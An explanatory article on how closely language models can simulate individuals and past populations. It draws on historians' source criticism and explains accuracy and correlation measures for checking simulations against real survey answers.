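# How faithfully language models simulate specific people and past populations

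## What it means for a language model to simulate a person or a population

A language model is a computer program trained to predict text. Simulating a person means making the model produce the answers that person would give. Simulating a population means making it produce a set of answers that vary as the population's answers would. Social scientists use these simulations to try out surveys and experiments cheaply, and companies use them to guess what customers want. More recently, researchers have asked whether the method can simulate people who are no longer alive. The fidelity of a simulation is how closely its answers match those of the people simulated, on some stated measure.

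Suppose a researcher uses a language model to simulate opinions about whether the state should execute murderers. If the model simulates one living person, such as a retired nurse in Ohio, the researcher can check its answer by asking her. If it simulates a living subgroup, such as Americans under thirty, it has to produce a spread of answers, which the researcher can compare with a survey. If it simulates Charles Darwin, the researcher can consult his surviving books and letters, but he may never have written about a given question. A whole past population, such as the people of England in 1900, also had a spread of opinion, but nobody measured it. Scientific opinion polling dates from the 1930s, as Dahiya (2026) recounts in *Mind the Gaps*.

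*From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, sorts simulated people into demographic types, well-known characters (including historical figures) and individuals known from their own data. The nurse, the under-thirties and Darwin each fit one of these categories. The English of 1900 are a demographic type at a particular date, and most of the difficulty in simulating them comes from the date.

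### Why a text predictor can imitate many speakers

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses this.

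Speakers matter even though they are not an explicit part of this procedure, because the training text had authors, and each author is more consistent than the collection as a whole. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both. Each article has a single, unnamed author and lists things that author believes.

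Suppose that the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, and that authors pick at random from the propositions they believe. If an article opens with a proposition from the first set, its author cannot be someone who believes only the second. The author is also twice as likely to believe only the first set as to believe both, because someone who believes both would draw from the first set only half the time. After four such propositions in a row, the odds are sixteen to one, and the probability that the fifth will also come from the first set is about 97 percent. A model that ignored authorship would put that probability at 50 percent and predict badly. Training for better prediction therefore favours a model that infers what kind of author is writing, even though the text never names the author.

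Real authors differ in much more than a list of beliefs, but the same reasoning applies to them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Persona and situation together predict what the speaker does, so identifying the persona makes the next sentence easier to predict. Marks, Lindsey and Olah write in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama.

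A prompt leaves open a range of possible speakers, and each further sentence narrows that range. The words "a retired nurse in Ohio" fit thousands of people, and a model given only those words may simulate any of them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares the model to a player of twenty questions who never chooses an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. Regenerating the final answer may produce a different object. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the writer janus, supplied early terms for this. It calls the trained model the simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, which can have opposite goals from one prompt to the next.

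The argument is limited because training supplies text but no direct evidence of anyone's state of mind. A model can therefore learn at most how people of a certain kind write, which may differ from what they would tell a pollster. It can learn about people who left no writing only from what others wrote about them. Andreas also stresses that real models infer an author's beliefs and aims much less reliably than the toy case suggests.

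### Base models and tuned models

A base model, which few members of the public ever use, is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into a tuned model by training it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, making helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies more likely and others less likely. Marks and colleagues describe this further training as refining one character, "the Assistant", from the many that the base model can produce, though they are unsure how complete this description is.

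Base models and tuned models respond differently to questions. Given only the line "Should the state put murderers to death?", a base model may continue with more essay questions, because such lines often appear in lists. The researcher has to write a document in which the simulated person's answer would come next. A tuned model follows a plain instruction to answer as a nurse, but then the Assistant is playing the nurse, and its own habits can affect the answer.

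Dahiya, whose company sells simulated audiences, argues that "a better assistant is a worse human simulator" because training on human ratings narrows the variety of a model's output until it answers as one agreeable average. Answering correctly can also make a simulation less faithful. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27, although a hole holds no dirt. A model that answers correctly for every persona has failed to simulate those people, even if it scores well.

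However, if tuning mostly makes one character the default, as Marks and colleagues propose, a good enough prompt can still elicit the others. Only comparisons with real people can show to what extent this is true.

### Four ways of aiming a model at a target

The easiest method is a persona prompt, a short text that describes whom the model should answer as. Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person backstories for GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Each backstory gave details such as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, and broke off where the respondent's answer would begin. They wrote one for each participant in several American surveys, so that the mix of backstories matched the people surveyed rather than the people who write on the internet. They called the resulting set of answers a "silicon sample", meaning a simulated sample. This procedure corrects only the makeup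 of the sample. If the model gives the wrong answers for poor young Republicans, including the right number of them does not correct those answers.

To simulate England in 1900, a researcher could take the mix of people from a census and state the year in the prompt. But Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a present-day model to adopt a period persona does not reliably keep out later knowledge.

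A second method puts a long personal record into the prompt. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that turn the model into a "digital twin" of a person, using their earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) list twins built from two-hour interviews and from a 500-question survey, and they built their own from ten years of one author's private messages. When a record is too long to include whole, software searches it and inserts the passages relevant to the question.

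If such a record is real, it narrows the range of possible speakers far more than a line of demographics does. *MemoryForge* (2026) presents a system that generates a lifetime of memories from a brief description. These memories make the prompt longer but add no evidence about any actual person.

Both kinds of prompt leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by training it further on the target's answers or writings. *MemoryForge* notes that this costs more, is impractical for personas that need frequent revision, and is not an option for models that developers offer only as a closed service. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes training on the distribution of a group's answers from training on the answers of individual people. The first rewards a model for reproducing the spread of answers,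 regardless of who gave which, while the second rewards it for matching each person. Dahiya takes an intermediate approach, sorting writers into several hundred clusters around well-documented individuals and training a separate add-on to the model for each cluster.

All of these methods normally start from a model whose training text includes the twentieth century. The remaining method is to train a new model, called a period model, from scratch on text written before a chosen date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, assembled 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 and removed traces of later handling, such as library stamps and web addresses. Tuning on example dialogues by modern people or modern models can reintroduce modern language, so they built their example replies from the words of period documents. Other groups have also trained period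 models. For example, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) announced talkie, a "vintage" model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, in *Introducing talkie*.

Training a model from scratch on historical text means that all the speakers it can simulate come from the past, but it doesn't select among them. A researcher who wants to simulate a farm labourer rather than a bishop still has to prompt the model for a labourer. The text that Luo and colleagues collected comes almost entirely from library books, and farm labourers wrote few of those.

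### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who says a simulation works may be claiming any of four things: that the overall average is right, that each subgroup is right, that each individual is right, or that the simulation reaches each answer for the person's own reasons. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for simulated players of a cooperation game, separating the overall course of play, the spread of behaviour among individuals, and the rule by which each player responds to the neighbours' actions.

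An invented village shows how much the claims differ. It has 100 adults, 50 farmers and 50 factory workers. Forty of the farmers and 10 of the factory workers favour the death penalty. Three simulations of the village all correctly put overall support at exactly 50%.

| | Farmers in favour | Factory workers in favour | Village in favour | Individuals matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real village | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 | |
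| Half of each group in favour, at random | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 | about 50 |
| Right share of each group, at random | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 100 | about 68 |
| Majority answer for the whole group | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 80 |

The simulation that splits each group in half matches the village's average exactly, but it misses the large difference between farmers and factory workers and does no better than a coin flip at predicting individuals. Because it draws at random, it also doesn't represent the villagers' reasons. Giving each group its correct share fixes the subgroup results but still gets about a third of the villagers wrong.

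As the last row shows, a simulation can score well on individuals and still caricature the groups. Perfect individual answers would guarantee perfect subgroups, and perfect subgroups would guarantee a perfect average, but imperfect scores do not follow that order. Giving every farmer the typical farmer's answer matches more individuals than the simulation with the correct shares, but it does so by assigning the typical answer even to the 20 people who disagree with their own group.

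Argyle and colleagues use the term "algorithmic fidelity" to mean that the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those within real subgroups. They ask for answers that readers cannot tell from human ones and that reveal the background given in the prompt, follow naturally from it, and show the same patterns as human data. They add that meeting these criteria does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual.

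A simulation could match the answers of all 100 villagers and still get their reasons wrong. For example, a factory worker might oppose the death penalty because a court wrongly convicted her brother, while the simulation gives the same answer for her on religious grounds. Nobody will notice the difference as long as the question stays the same. But if the question is about murderers whose guilt is beyond doubt, she may change her mind while the simulation still gives its original answer.

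Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, call the missing property "reasoning fidelity", which means capturing how a person's beliefs depend on one another and change when circumstances do. They consider the objection that people, too, often invent their reasons afterwards. They reply that even a poor human justification draws on memories and values the person already had, whereas a model's may have no such basis. That seems right for a one-line persona prompt, but less clearly so for a digital twin whose prompt contains the story of the brother's trial.

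Older computer models of society have a related problem, called equifinality. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) explains that very different rules for individuals can produce statistically indistinguishable overall patterns. Researchers could read the rules in those older models, but they can't simply look up the rules in a language model's weights. The practical test is therefore to change the circumstances and see whether the person and the simulation change together.

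### Asking again

That test needs a person who can answer. A researcher can record the simulated reply before putting the altered question to the nurse in Ohio, so her answer cannot have been in the model's training data. Asking her the original question a second time shows how consistent her own answers are, and therefore how closely a simulation could reasonably be expected to match them. David Broska, a Stanford sociology student, says in Miller's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025) that an experiment on human behaviour "needs to ground out in human data", and researchers can always collect more data from living people.

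Nobody can put new questions to Darwin or to the people of England in 1900, so simulations of them have to be checked against surviving records. Yakura and colleagues note that archives are fixed and that selection shaped what went into them. Much of what survives is also likely to be in the training text of present-day models, so a correct answer may only repeat the source. A period model excludes later knowledge, but Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that talking to one does not establish what people of the time believed.

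Hullman and colleagues describe how researchers commonly work around missing data by showing that a simulation matches people where human answers exist, then relying on it where they do not. Some researchers would extend this to past attitudes. Hullman and colleagues object that a match in one setting cannot rule out systematic error in another, and this objection is strongest for past populations. Applying a result from living Americans to English people in 1900 means assuming that whatever made the model accurate for people who answer online surveys also makes it accurate for people who died before such surveys existed. If Darwin never addressed a question, there is no answer to compare with the simulated one, which is only as credible as the grounds for thinking it follows from his own reasons. Historians have always had to work from what the dead happened to leave behind, and they developed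 their rules of evidence because of that limit.

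## How historians reconstruct what the dead thought

Before historians use a document to learn what somebody thought, they have to establish what the document is. In this work, called source criticism, they ask who made the document, when, for whom and why, how the surviving copy came down, and whether other sources that agree with it are really independent of it. In a famous example from 1440, the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla examined the Donation of Constantine, a decree in which the fourth-century emperor supposedly gave the popes power over the western empire. Medieval popes had relied on it, but Valla showed that its Latin could not be Constantine's. Among other errors, it listed "satraps" among the officials of Rome, which had none, and that anachronism alone was enough to raise suspicion of forgery.

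A genuine document still leaves the harder question of what its author was thinking.

### Re-enacting a thought

The best-known answer comes from the British philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood in *The Idea of History*, published posthumously in 1946. He argued that historians cannot observe the past, and that simply trusting a witness gives them belief, not knowledge. Instead, they have to re-enact past thoughts in their own minds.

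His example is an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman laws. A historian who can translate the edict knows only what the words mean. To understand it as a decision, she must picture the situation as the emperor saw it, work out what he could have done about it, and see the reasons for choosing this course over the others.

The phrase "as the emperor saw it" is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* quotes Collingwood's remark about a man who finds it hard to cross the mountains because he fears the devils in them. A historian who objects that there are no devils has explained nothing, because the man's belief was part of his situation. The historian need not share the belief and can still say that it is false. Collingwood thought that nobody can rethink a thought without also judging it, since the historian brings all of her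 own knowledge to the rethinking.

He also made the stronger claim that someone who understands today why the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal is thinking the same thought Euclid had, not a copy of it. Euclid's mood and surroundings are gone, but on this view the content of his thought can recur in anyone who follows the proof. Historians can therefore, in principle, know the minds of the dead in the same way that we know the mind of a friend who writes us a letter.

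A historian who re-enacts a thought of Euclid's or the emperor's needs a way to know that it was theirs and not her own. Collingwood answered with the case of a man trying to recover his own past thought. The man remembers walking in a garden at night twenty years ago, wrestling with an idea. He remembers the scent of the flowers, but if he relies on memory for the idea itself, he will probably substitute one that came to him later. Politicians do this in their memoirs when they describe the policies they once advocated. The only remedy is evidence from the time, such as a letter or a reliable report of something said or done. Re-enactment is a way of interpreting such evidence, so the historian cannot do without it.

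Collingwood set limits on his own method. He accepted that nobody will ever know how the flowers smelt in the garden of Epicurus. More importantly, he held that only acts done on purpose can have a history, which includes politics, war, business and moral conduct but excludes unconscious habits of mind. If people in some earlier society really saw ghosts because of ways of thinking they were unaware of, a modern historian cannot revive those ways of thinking at will and can only collect the reports. Similarly, historians can study the customs people built around eating, but not hunger.

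Collingwood's method of re-enactment leaves out much of what went on in people's heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records the objection that he made history too rational, when much of what people did was not. It answers that he was distinguishing the search for reasons from the search for natural laws, not telling working historians what to leave out. That is a fair defence of the philosophy, but it doesn't help a historian who wants to know what a frightened crowd felt. Lawton (2023), in *All History is the History of Emotion*, argues that Collingwood deliberately excluded emotion and was wrong to, because it is inseparable from human experience. She tries to rebuild re-enactment to include it, drawing partly on his manuscript on folktales. Dray (1980), in *Collingwood's Historical Individualism*, reports a different complaint, that re-enactment explains little about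 large-scale events and social conditions.

The method therefore works best for one person who faced a known problem and left a record of the decision. It is much weaker for a population's opinions, most of which nobody ever worked out as an argument.

### What an age could think

To see a choice as the emperor saw it, the historian needs to know which options could have occurred to him. Lucien Febvre, a French historian and co-founder of the journal *Annales*, studied this question. In *La sensibilité et l'histoire* (1941), he discussed how to reconstruct the emotional life of the past. In *The Problem of Unbelief in the Sixteenth Century*, published a year later, he attacked the literary scholar Abel Lefranc for reading François Rabelais, the author of comic novels about giants, as a secret atheist. Macat's *Lucien Febvre's "The Problem of Unbelief in the 16th Century"*, a study guide,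 gives the conclusion in its strong form, that Rabelais was not an unbeliever and could not have been one, because nobody in that time and place could conceive of a world without God.

Febvre first considered the contemporaries who called Rabelais an atheist. Writers of the time used that word for anyone whose theology they disliked, so the accusation proves little. He then described how thoroughly the Church ordered ordinary life from baptism to burial, with bells dividing the day and saints' days the year, so that a person who rejected Christianity would have had to break with all of these customs.

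The last part of Febvre's argument concerns what he called mental tools (*outillage mental*), the words, concepts, instruments and methods of proof available in an age. The French of Rabelais's day had no words for "absolute", "relative", "abstract", "concrete" or "causality". Few people measured time precisely, and many did not know their own age. Scholars had no agreed method for telling the impossible from the rare. Febvre argued that a person of that time could resent priests or doubt a miracle, but could not build these doubts into a reasoned alternative to Christianity. Crediting Rabelais with one was anachronism, which Febvre considered the worst sin a historian could commit.

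Critics have replied that Febvre made the sixteenth century too uniform. People can have an idea that their language has no word for, and educated people like Rabelais also read Latin and Greek. Printers had already published Lucretius, the Roman poet who denied that the gods made the world or take any interest in it. In a 1988 article on Febvre, David Wootton argued similarly that unbelief was possible in the period. Carlo Ginzburg, an Italian historian, objected that Febvre's "men of the sixteenth century" were really a small educated minority.

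*General Introduction*, an essay on what was acceptable in the sixteenth century, follows the scholar Jean-Pierre Cavaillé in declining to call unbelief unthinkable, and notes that scholars have recently asked what was unsayable instead. The two explanations predict the same evidence. There would be no atheist books from Rabelais's France if nobody could conceive of atheism, or if some people did but knew that the authorities might burn them for expressing it. Where it was dangerous to state a belief, the absence of such statements is therefore little evidence that nobody held it.

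Febvre's argument still holds for many ideas. Nobody in 1530 had an opinion about natural selection, because the idea depends on others that did not exist yet. But his evidence more often suggests that an idea was hard to conceive than that it was impossible to conceive.

### What an author could have meant

Quentin Skinner, a British historian of political thought, moved the question from whole periods to individual authors. The article that made his name, *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (Skinner, 1969), attacked colleagues who treated old books as contributions to modern debates. He proposed that a historian may not say someone meant or did something if that person "could never be brought to accept" it as a correct description of what they had meant or done.

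Skinner's example is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who distinguished the executive role of a ruler from the legislative role of the people. Modern readers know the doctrine that freedom depends on separating these two powers, so scholars argued over whether Marsilius had founded it. But the doctrine grew out of a theory about why the Roman Republic fell, first proposed some two centuries after his death. Marsilius took his remarks from Aristotle, they were not about freedom, and he could not have been contributing to a debate whose terms did not yet exist. For the same reason, Skinner thought it meaningless to say that Locke "anticipated" a later philosopher, or to blame an author for failing to do something he never attempted.

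To apply the rule, the historian first establishes what a person could conventionally have been doing with such words on such an occasion, then uses other texts of the time to decide which of these the writer was doing. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, repeats Skinner's example from Machiavelli, who wrote that mercenary armies always undermine liberty. The sentence is easy to understand, but a reader cannot tell what Machiavelli was doing when he wrote it without knowing whether it was a commonplace or a provocation in his Florence. A passage may even have been a joke that every contemporary would have recognised.

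Skinner also warned against making an author seem more consistent than he was. Locke defended markedly authoritarian politics in his early writings and more liberal views in his fifties. Historians who describe "Locke's political thought" as one system attribute to the younger man opinions that he would have rejected. A description of what Locke thought therefore needs to specify the date.

Richard Rorty, an American philosopher, considered how much a historian may explain to the dead before asking whether they accept a description of what they thought. The blog post *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014) quotes his 1984 essay on this at length. Rorty was interested both in the Aristotle who walked the streets of Athens and in an ideally reasonable and educated Aristotle, who could learn what people have found out since and admit his mistakes. He considered both reconstructions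 legitimate as long as nobody confuses them. Historians should be able to agree about what Locke would have said to a Hobbes who had lived a few decades longer, and a newly discovered manuscript might even confirm it. But they shouldn't expect to agree about a re-educated Plato, because each modern school would educate him differently.

Lamb's own objection is to Skinner's further claim that there are no lasting philosophical questions, only particular answers to particular questions. Some authors plainly meant to write about matters that would outlive them, and reading them that way respects their intention. The objection seems right, but it doesn't conflict with the rule, because such authors would accept that description of what they meant.

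Skinner conceded that nobody reads an old text without expectations about what it must be saying. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer thought understanding starts from such expectations. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he compared an interpreter's position to a horizon, meaning everything that can be seen from where one stands. Readers approach a text with questions and assumptions from their own time, many of which they have never noticed. When a passage makes no sense on those assumptions, readers can notice the assumptions and revise them. But they do this from inside their own horizon, which shifts and widens but never disappears. Gadamer called the outcome a fusion of horizons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that each new attempt to understand the past has to arrive at a different understanding of it.

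Collingwood would have disagreed. He thought that a historian could learn to see Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon as a Roman would who knew that no general could lawfully cross the river with an army. The American critic E. D. Hirsch raised a related objection in 1967, arguing that if the meaning of a text changes with its readers, no reading can be correct. Gadamer answered that a text can still contradict a reader's expectations, so some readings can be ruled out. The case of Marsilius partly supports both sides. Historians used evidence to correct a specific modern assumption about him, but they examined that passage in the first place because the separation of powers mattered to them.

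### A miller before the Inquisition

Ginzburg's *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976) tries to reconstruct the mind of a man who, unlike emperors, novelists and philosophers, left very little text of his own. Domenico Scandella, known as Menocchio, was a miller born in 1532 in Montereale, a village in Friuli in north-eastern Italy. He could read and write, and had served as the village's mayor. After someone denounced him in 1583, the Inquisition tried him the following year and imprisoned him for nearly two years. It tried him again in 1599, and the authorities then executed him.

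Most of what Ginzburg knew about Menocchio's ideas came from the trial papers, in which a notary recorded the questions and answers. The judges wanted to find out which heresies he held and who had taught them to him. The papers exist because Menocchio talked about religion to his neighbours and one of them reported it, so a miller who had the same ideas but kept them to himself would have left no such record.

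Menocchio told the court that in the beginning everything was chaos. A mass formed out of it, as cheese forms in milk, and worms appeared in the mass. These were the angels, and God was among them. The judges, trained in theology, tried to turn this into propositions they could assess. They asked whether God had always existed or came from the chaos, whether the soul died with the body, and whether the soul and the spirit were the same thing. Menocchio's answers shifted from session to session. He may have drawn some of the distinctions in the transcript for the first time because a theologian demanded them. He was also in danger, so his apologies and retractions are poor evidence of what he believed.

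Ginzburg therefore gave special weight to answers that did not fit the questions. The cheese was one, since no inquisitor's manual would have led a judge to suggest it. A neighbour also recalled Menocchio describing a world that thickened like cheese and bred worms, though in his version the worms became men, not angels. Together, the accounts make it very likely that Menocchio used the image in the village, but they do not settle the details of his theory.

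Ginzburg then compared Menocchio's ideas with the books he had read. Menocchio and the witnesses mentioned about a dozen, several of them borrowed, including a Bible in Italian and the travels attributed to Sir John Mandeville. Mandeville's descriptions of distant peoples and their religions helped to persuade Menocchio that everyone believes his own faith to be the right one. Ginzburg found that Menocchio had repeatedly seized on a detail, enlarged it and ignored the rest. He inferred that Menocchio was interpreting the books through ideas he already had. He also inferred that these ideas came from an old oral culture of the peasantry.

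The first inference has better support than the second because anyone can check it by comparing the transcript with the books. The second depends on an oral culture, which left hardly any direct evidence. Paola Zambelli argued in 1979 that a learned source was possible, since philosophers at nearby Padua discussed how living things could arise from inert matter. Dominick LaCapra, an American historian, objected in 1985 that Ginzburg relied too heavily on a single popular culture to explain what Menocchio made of his books. Andrea Del Col, who published the trial records in 1990, looked for traces of the Cathars, a medieval heretical movement.

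Critics also disputed how much one miller could show about anyone else. His neighbours found him odd. Ginzburg agreed that he was not a typical peasant, but argued that an exceptional person can still show the limits of what a culture allowed its members to think. Ginzburg also described another miller, Pellegrino Baroni, whom the Inquisition had tried near Modena for some similar opinions.

Two cases are enough to show that a village miller could arrive at ideas far from the Church's teaching. This is strong evidence against a uniform sixteenth-century mind, though not directly against Febvre's thesis about atheism, because Menocchio believed in a God of some sort. The two cases cannot show how common such ideas were. Both men are known only because a court picked them out, and the people a court picks out are not a representative sample, so historians could not work out what proportion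 of millers agreed with Menocchio even from a thousand more trials.

### Petitions, silences and imagined scenes

Menocchio's judges decided what he had to talk about, but in other records the speakers themselves had a strong reason to shape the story. A person who had killed someone in sixteenth-century France could ask the king for a pardon. The petitioner told the story, a royal notary wrote it up as a letter, and the petitioner later had to defend it before a court. The king might pardon a killing done in self-defence, by accident or in sudden anger, but was not supposed to pardon a planned murder. In *Fiction in the Archives* (1987), Natalie Zemon Davis read these letters as crafted stories. A man who had hated his neighbour for years had good reason to leave that out and start with the drink and the insult on the afternoon of the killing, so that it seemed to be done in sudden anger.

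Davis was interested in how people shaped events into a story. They do this with true events as well as false ones, so she did not conclude that the letters were lies. How reliable a source is depends on the question a historian asks of it. Such a letter is weak evidence of what one killer felt, but much better evidence of what contemporaries found believable, because the petitioner had to persuade them. Anger, for example, was a less acceptable excuse for a woman, so women who sought pardon had to find other ways to tell their stories.

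Many people never reached a notary. Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that people create silences at four points: when they make a record, when they assemble an archive, when they select facts for a story, and when they decide which stories matter. His main case is the revolution in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. In 1790 a colonist wrote to his wife that the enslaved people there were calm and a revolt was impossible. They revolted in 1791 and went on to end slavery in the colony.

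The colonists and their correspondents wrote a great deal, but very little writing by the enslaved survives. Revolution was unthinkable to the planters, and a historian who judged only by the bulk of the writing from before 1791 might wrongly conclude that it was unthinkable to everyone. Ten times as many planters' letters would only make that conclusion look better supported. Historians who ask, as Febvre did, what an age could think must also ask who in that age was doing the thinking.

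Saidiya Hartman, an American scholar of slavery, asks what a writer can do when almost no evidence about a person survives. Her essay "Venus in Two Acts" (2008) concerns two girls who died on the slave ship *Recovery*. A London court tried the captain for their murder in 1792 and acquitted him. The records call one of the girls Venus but contain almost nothing else about her. Hartman describes a method she calls critical fabulation, which means using the surviving records to imagine what might have happened while acknowledging their limits. She imagines a friendship between the two girls but does not present it as fact. In *Wayward Lives, Beautiful Experiments* (2019) she goes further, narrating the inner lives of young Black women in Philadelphia and New York from sources such as prison files, social workers' reports and rent collectors' journals.

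The argument for this is that a historian who keeps to the file can show the people in it only as their captors and inspectors described them. The argument against it is that readers of a vivid scene may lose track of which parts came from the file, and that the imagined thoughts may belong to the present-day writer, like the later ideas in Collingwood's political memoirs. Both arguments seem right. An imagined friendship can remind readers that these girls had lives the court ignored, but it is not evidence of what either of them thought.

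### Five checks for a simulation

When a language model answers as a dead person, researchers can judge its answer by the same standards as a historian's reconstruction. Suppose a researcher asks a model to say, as an English farm labourer in 1900, whether the state should execute murderers, and it writes a fluent paragraph in favour. Five checks help the researcher judge how good that paragraph is as evidence of what such a labourer thought.

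1. **Who left records?** Farm labourers wrote few books, so the answer may draw mostly on what clergymen, landowners and journalists wrote about them. The researcher should find out how much of the relevant text came from labourers themselves. A larger collection does not help if the additions come from the same kinds of author, as with the planters' letters. If hardly any of it came from labourers, the result is at best a picture of how other people saw them.

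2. **For whom was the source written?** Some labourers' words survive in court testimony and in requests for poor relief, where the listener could punish or pay them. A model that has learned from such records may reproduce the way labourers spoke to a magistrate. The researcher's question can also shape the answer, as the inquisitors' questions did, so it is worth asking in several ways and as several people, such as an employer and a fellow labourer.

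3. **What was thinkable?** An answer that mentions DNA evidence fails at once. A subtler failure is an argument in modern terms that the labourer could not have accepted as a description of his own view, which is Skinner's rule. Researchers have begun to measure anachronism of this kind in models. But the check also applies in the other direction. Campaigners had been calling for an end to hanging for decades by 1900, so opposition to it was certainly thinkable, and a simulation that only ever repeats the common opinion of its period would have no room for a Menocchio.

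4. **How typical is the speaker?** A model asked for a sixteenth-century miller from Friuli may well produce something like Menocchio, because his are the words that survive and that scholars have discussed. One convincing labourer shows at most that a labourer could have held this view. A claim about labourers in general needs a spread of answers and some outside evidence that the spread is right. Giving every labourer the typical answer would flatten the group, a fault that researchers also find in simulations of living people.

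5. **Is inference marked as inference?** Readers of Ginzburg can separate the transcript from his comparison with the books, and both from his theory about peasant culture. A model can present a quotation, a reasonable inference and an invention in the same confident prose. The researcher should label each claim as recorded, inferred or invented, and should trace the recorded ones to actual documents, since a model asked for its sources may invent those too. If the only support for the labourer's paragraph is that it sounds right, the researcher should label it as invented.

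## How the match between simulation and people is measured

When real people have answered the same question as a simulation, a researcher can measure how far apart their answers are instead of judging whether the simulated answer sounds right. There are several ways to measure this, and a simulation can do well on one and fail on another.

Some studies still judge a simulation by whether its answers sound human. Hullman and colleagues, who reviewed how researchers validate simulations, describe several that asked people to tell simulated answers from human ones and treated their failure as evidence of validity. This test shows only that somebody might have given the answer, so a simulation that gave a nurse her neighbour's opinions would pass.

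### How far off each answer is

Individual accuracy is the usual starting point for simulations of specific people:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between real and simulated answers ÷ range of the scale)

One measure of accuracy divides the gap between the person's answer and the simulated answer by the range of the scale, then subtracts the result from 1. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so if a person answers 5 and the simulation answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A perfect match scores 1, and a simulated 7 for a person who answered 1 scores 0. On yes-or-no questions, the average score is the share of answers that match. When the options have no order, as with religious denominations, researchers also count exact matches.

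Even guesses score well on this measure, so a score of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. If a person and a simulation each pick a number from 1 to 7 at random, the average gap between the two numbers is 2.29, so the accuracy is 1 − 2.29/6, or 0.62. A simulation that always answers 4 scores 0.71 against people who answer at random. If people avoid the ends of the scale and answer 3, 4 and 5 equally often, the same simulation scores 0.89, although it contains no information about any of them.

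### Whether the simulation ranks people correctly

The second standard measure is the correlation between real and simulated answers. It is positive when people with higher real answers also tend to have higher simulated ones:

correlation = covariance of real and simulated answers ÷ (standard deviation of real answers × standard deviation of simulated answers)

The correlation between simulated and real answers is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average product of the two answers' differences from their own means, and the standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their mean. The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means the simulated answers do not help tell who scored higher.

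Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use a small example to explain why accuracy and correlation can differ. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, and answer 2 and 4 out of 7. One simulation answers 3 for both, and another answers 3 and 5. Both are off by one point for each person, so both have an accuracy of 0.83, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. Its correlation is 1, though any two answers in the right order would give that. The first simulation's correlation is undefined because its answers do not vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

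A simulation can also correlate well with people's answers but have low accuracy. If three people answer 1, 2 and 3 and the simulation answers 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect but the accuracy is only 0.33. Which error matters depends on the purpose. A campaign deciding which voters to telephone needs the right order, while a government estimating how many people support a law needs the right level. Changes to a simulation can also affect only one measure. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey and found that letting the model reason before answering raised the correlation but left accuracy unchanged.

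A reported correlation can also mean two different things, which Zhang and Ma (2026) distinguish in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. A correlation across people measures how well the simulation ranks respondents by their answers to one question. A correlation across questions measures how well it ranks statements by how much one respondent agrees with them. In this invented example, three people rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and the simulation gives the same set of answers for each person.

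| | Parents should feed their children | Taxes are too high | Stealing is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Simulation of each of them | 7 | 4 | 1 |

For each person, the correlation between simulated and real answers across questions is at least 0.98. But on any single question, the simulated answers don't correlate with the real ones across people, so they can't be used to tell, for example, who minds taxes most. Correlations across questions are usually higher than correlations across people because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others, and a model can learn that pattern without learning anything about a specific person.

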